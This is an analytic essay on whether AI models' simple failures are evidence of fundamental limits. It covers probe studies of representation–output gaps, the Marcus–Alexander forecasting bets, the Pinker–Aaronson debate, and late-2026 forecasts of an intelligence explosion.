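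Researchers who find the right answer inside a model may not be able to make the model output it. Ait Hou and colleagues changed the strength of one late component, which corrected about 20 percent of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's errors on lists of odd length. The same change corrected only about 5 percent of errors in Google's Gemma 2, which made the same kind of mistake. When they applied the change to all of Qwen's answers, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong.

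Similar studies have produced conflicting results on whether size helps. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found that models could represent the number of times a letter occurs in a word, but that their last layers suppressed the correct answer. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did this as much as those with 2 or 3 billion, and the researchers call the fault structural. But they tested no larger models and didn't let any model write out steps. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and reports a comparable gap between what they represent and what they answer. But in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed, while those with 3 and 7 billion answered correctly.

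Some of these faults may be easy to correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that judged whether conclusions followed from premises and was right half the time, no better than chance. The model tended to favour one answer, and correcting for this with a single number fitted on other types of problem raised its accuracy to 81 percent. A critic who had seen only the first score would have concluded that the model couldn't follow an argument.

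Outsiders can run these tests only on models whose parameters are public. That excludes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so arguments about the leading systems still depend mostly on their written output.

### What counts as a repaired failure

A forecaster can also ask how often similar failures have disappeared before. The answer depends on whether one counts single prompts or broad abilities. Alexander counts prompts, and models eventually handled nearly all of the ones he followed, including all five in his image bet. Marcus, who counts abilities, accuses Alexander of inferring that models have mastered a whole skill from their success on some prompts.

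Both can be right about the same model. Imagine ten broad abilities, each covering ten kinds of task, with ten prompts for each kind. A kind of task counts as repaired only if the model gets all ten of its prompts right, and an ability only if it gets all hundred right. If errors fall at random, the three counts come out like this:

| Prompts answered correctly | Kinds of task repaired | Broad abilities repaired |
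|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who counts each ability as either present or absent will see no progress for a long time and then a great deal at once. Real errors cluster, so the change is usually less abrupt. People would also fail the strictest count, because nobody answers a hundred easy questions of every kind without a mistake.

For most forecasts, it seems best to count failures by kind of task, such as reading clocks. A kind of task is narrow enough to test with fresh questions and wide enough that memorised answers don't help. A developer can patch a single prompt, and a broad ability such as compositionality has no fixed boundary, so a critic can always find a new example. The right unit still depends on the purpose, and a hospital deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised has good reason to count as Marcus does.

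The record of past failures may be skewed, because people remember the famous ones and developers have more reason to fix those. It should also include the search programs of the 1970s, whose critics were right.

### Forecasts with a date

Marcus needed less than an hour to find half a dozen pictures that GPT-4o got wrong in ways a teenager would notice. In July 2025 he predicted that such mistakes would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, arguing that language models have built-in limits. ChatGPT Images 2.0 couldn't draw a seven-legged spider, which suggests that they were still easy to find in 2026.

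Marcus's forecast could come true even if his reason for it is wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of counterexamples still being easy to find is 95 percent if the approach is limited and 60 percent if it is not. Someone who began with a 50 percent belief that the approach is limited would move to 61 percent if the forecast came true and to 11 percent if it failed. Marcus therefore deserves credit for taking a real risk, but a success would support his theory only modestly.

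"Easy to find" also needs a definition before the date arrives. A fair test might give a critic one hour to write ten new prompts, allow the model four attempts at each, and have judges compare its pictures with those of a human illustrator.

Alexander had refused a similar bet that Marcus offered about GPT-4 in 2022, because he expected to lose it. Both of them expected the same result, so the bet couldn't have shown which of them was right about the approach. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offered five forecasts on which they might differ. The last column of the table gives Marcus's reply from *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, with his two figures reversed to match Alexander's wording.

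| Forecast of June 2022 | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model will be significantly better than those of 2022, as Marcus himself will admit | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Found the wording too vague |
| The first AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Found "descendant" too loose |
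| The same, and without a shift to the symbolic hybrids that Marcus favours | 66% | 20% |
| No further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

Marcus reasonably treated the failures of large models as "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives, and he complained that Alexander had made him sound as if he claimed proof. On the last forecast, Alexander's 40 percent is odds of 2 to 3 and Marcus's 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, a factor of six apart. A single failure that survived every change, with the illustrative ratio of 8, would have moved Alexander to about Marcus's position, but fifty screenshots from one afternoon would not have been enough.

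Their wording has since become a problem. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system that could write symbolic statements to a memory and read them back. A reasoning model that keeps notes and runs code comes fairly close to that. But Alexander had said that additions such as sensors and larger attention windows would not count, and a judge could easily put notes and code in the same category.

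The second forecast is also hard to score. Alexander's example of success was beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's, and GPT-4 answered all fifteen of those in 2023. But GPT-6.2 Astra still makes some errors on Humanity's First Exam that most people would find embarrassing.

Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if GPT-10 were just a bigger GPT-3 and could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films. Developers have added a great deal to their models besides size, so nobody can hold him to this promise.

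### What Pinker and Aaronson disagreed about

Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in the same month about what the failures were evidence of, in an exchange on Aaronson's blog titled *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether making such models larger is the way to build better AI.

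On the scientific question, Pinker saw Marcus and Davis's trick questions as experiments on a hypothesis about the human mind. Scientists aren't accused of moving the goalposts when they design a more sensitive experiment, so the critics could fairly write new questions when models passed the old ones. As further evidence, he noted that GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language after three years.

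That is strong evidence that children don't learn as GPT-3 does, but weak evidence about the engineering question, because a company can give a model 10,000 years of text. Pinker himself similarly said that a machine, such as an aeroplane, can match or exceed a natural system while working differently. Step 4 of the toy objection is about engineering, so a failure that only shows that a model is unlike a person doesn't support it.

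Pinker thought the engineering question was badly posed if the goal was general intelligence. He defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets". Aaronson admitted he had no definition of general intelligence, but argued that an example was enough. He would count a program as superintelligent if it said whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thought a thousand times faster. He considered whether anyone could build such a program to be an engineering question.

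Pinker answered that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would hardly help, and that experiments would still take just as long. Aaronson replied that the imagined program would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possibilities, which answers the objection about search but not the one about experiments.

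Aaronson also listed what people would learn by the end of the decade, including whether models could reject absurd premises and produce original mathematical proofs. Models have since produced such proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, jokingly borrows a dismissive 2021 name for language models. At a dinner the evening before the news, someone asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure. Models have made less progress on absurd premises. The best model in Wu and colleagues' test of impossible requests handled only a little over half of them.

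These results don't settle the disagreement. A system that proves theorems but overlooks a school pick-up fits Pinker's picture of many separate abilities quite well, but "gadget" is a less accurate word for it, because the same model also writes programs and completes freelance projects that nobody designed it for.

### Forecasts in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

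Progress in mathematics helped persuade him. He recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 one had taken 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks AI research resembles the part of mathematics where models do best, because a researcher can quickly measure whether a new idea makes training more efficient. A report by METR, an independent AI evaluator, also influenced him. It concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data, so readers have to take some of this on trust.

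Patel knows how easily people read too much into a success. In his interview *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls that in 2023 he asked Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected the medal to be one more benchmark, and Patel now calls that answer wise.

Patel's new forecast allows for the weaknesses of present models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He argues that models good at AI research could fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and that this would remove the other weaknesses. His forecast should therefore change a great deal if models fail at choosing which experiment to run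 next, but hardly at all if they miscount coffee mugs.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but compares it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and changed little outside chess. He stresses the role of Alpöge's guidance, the Lean checker and its library of over two million lines of mathematics, none of which has a close equivalent in medicine or business. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, so on his theory the proof was less surprising and should change his views less. The comparison to Deep Blue is harder to reconcile with the fact that general-purpose language models, unlike a chess computer, have improved at many other things in the same period.

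Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Patel for reasons unrelated to simple failures. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up AI research by itself for long if computing power and data stay roughly fixed. He gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at over 50 percent. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, though both told Patel that the gap was not huge.

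According to Noahpinion, the technologist Ramez Naam also doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent, citing diminishing returns and evidence that AI still automates only short pieces of research work. The fast forecast depends on AI's ability to automate research, so evidence about that ability is much more relevant than a list of amusing mistakes.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should have become shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier. A forecaster who already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported about their own pace should have expected most of what METR reported, and so should have changed their forecast little.

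Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control a robot to fold laundry at about human speed. Marcus's predictions are for the same year, and both sets could be right, since a model that beats every game on Steam might still draw eight legs when asked for a seven-legged spider.
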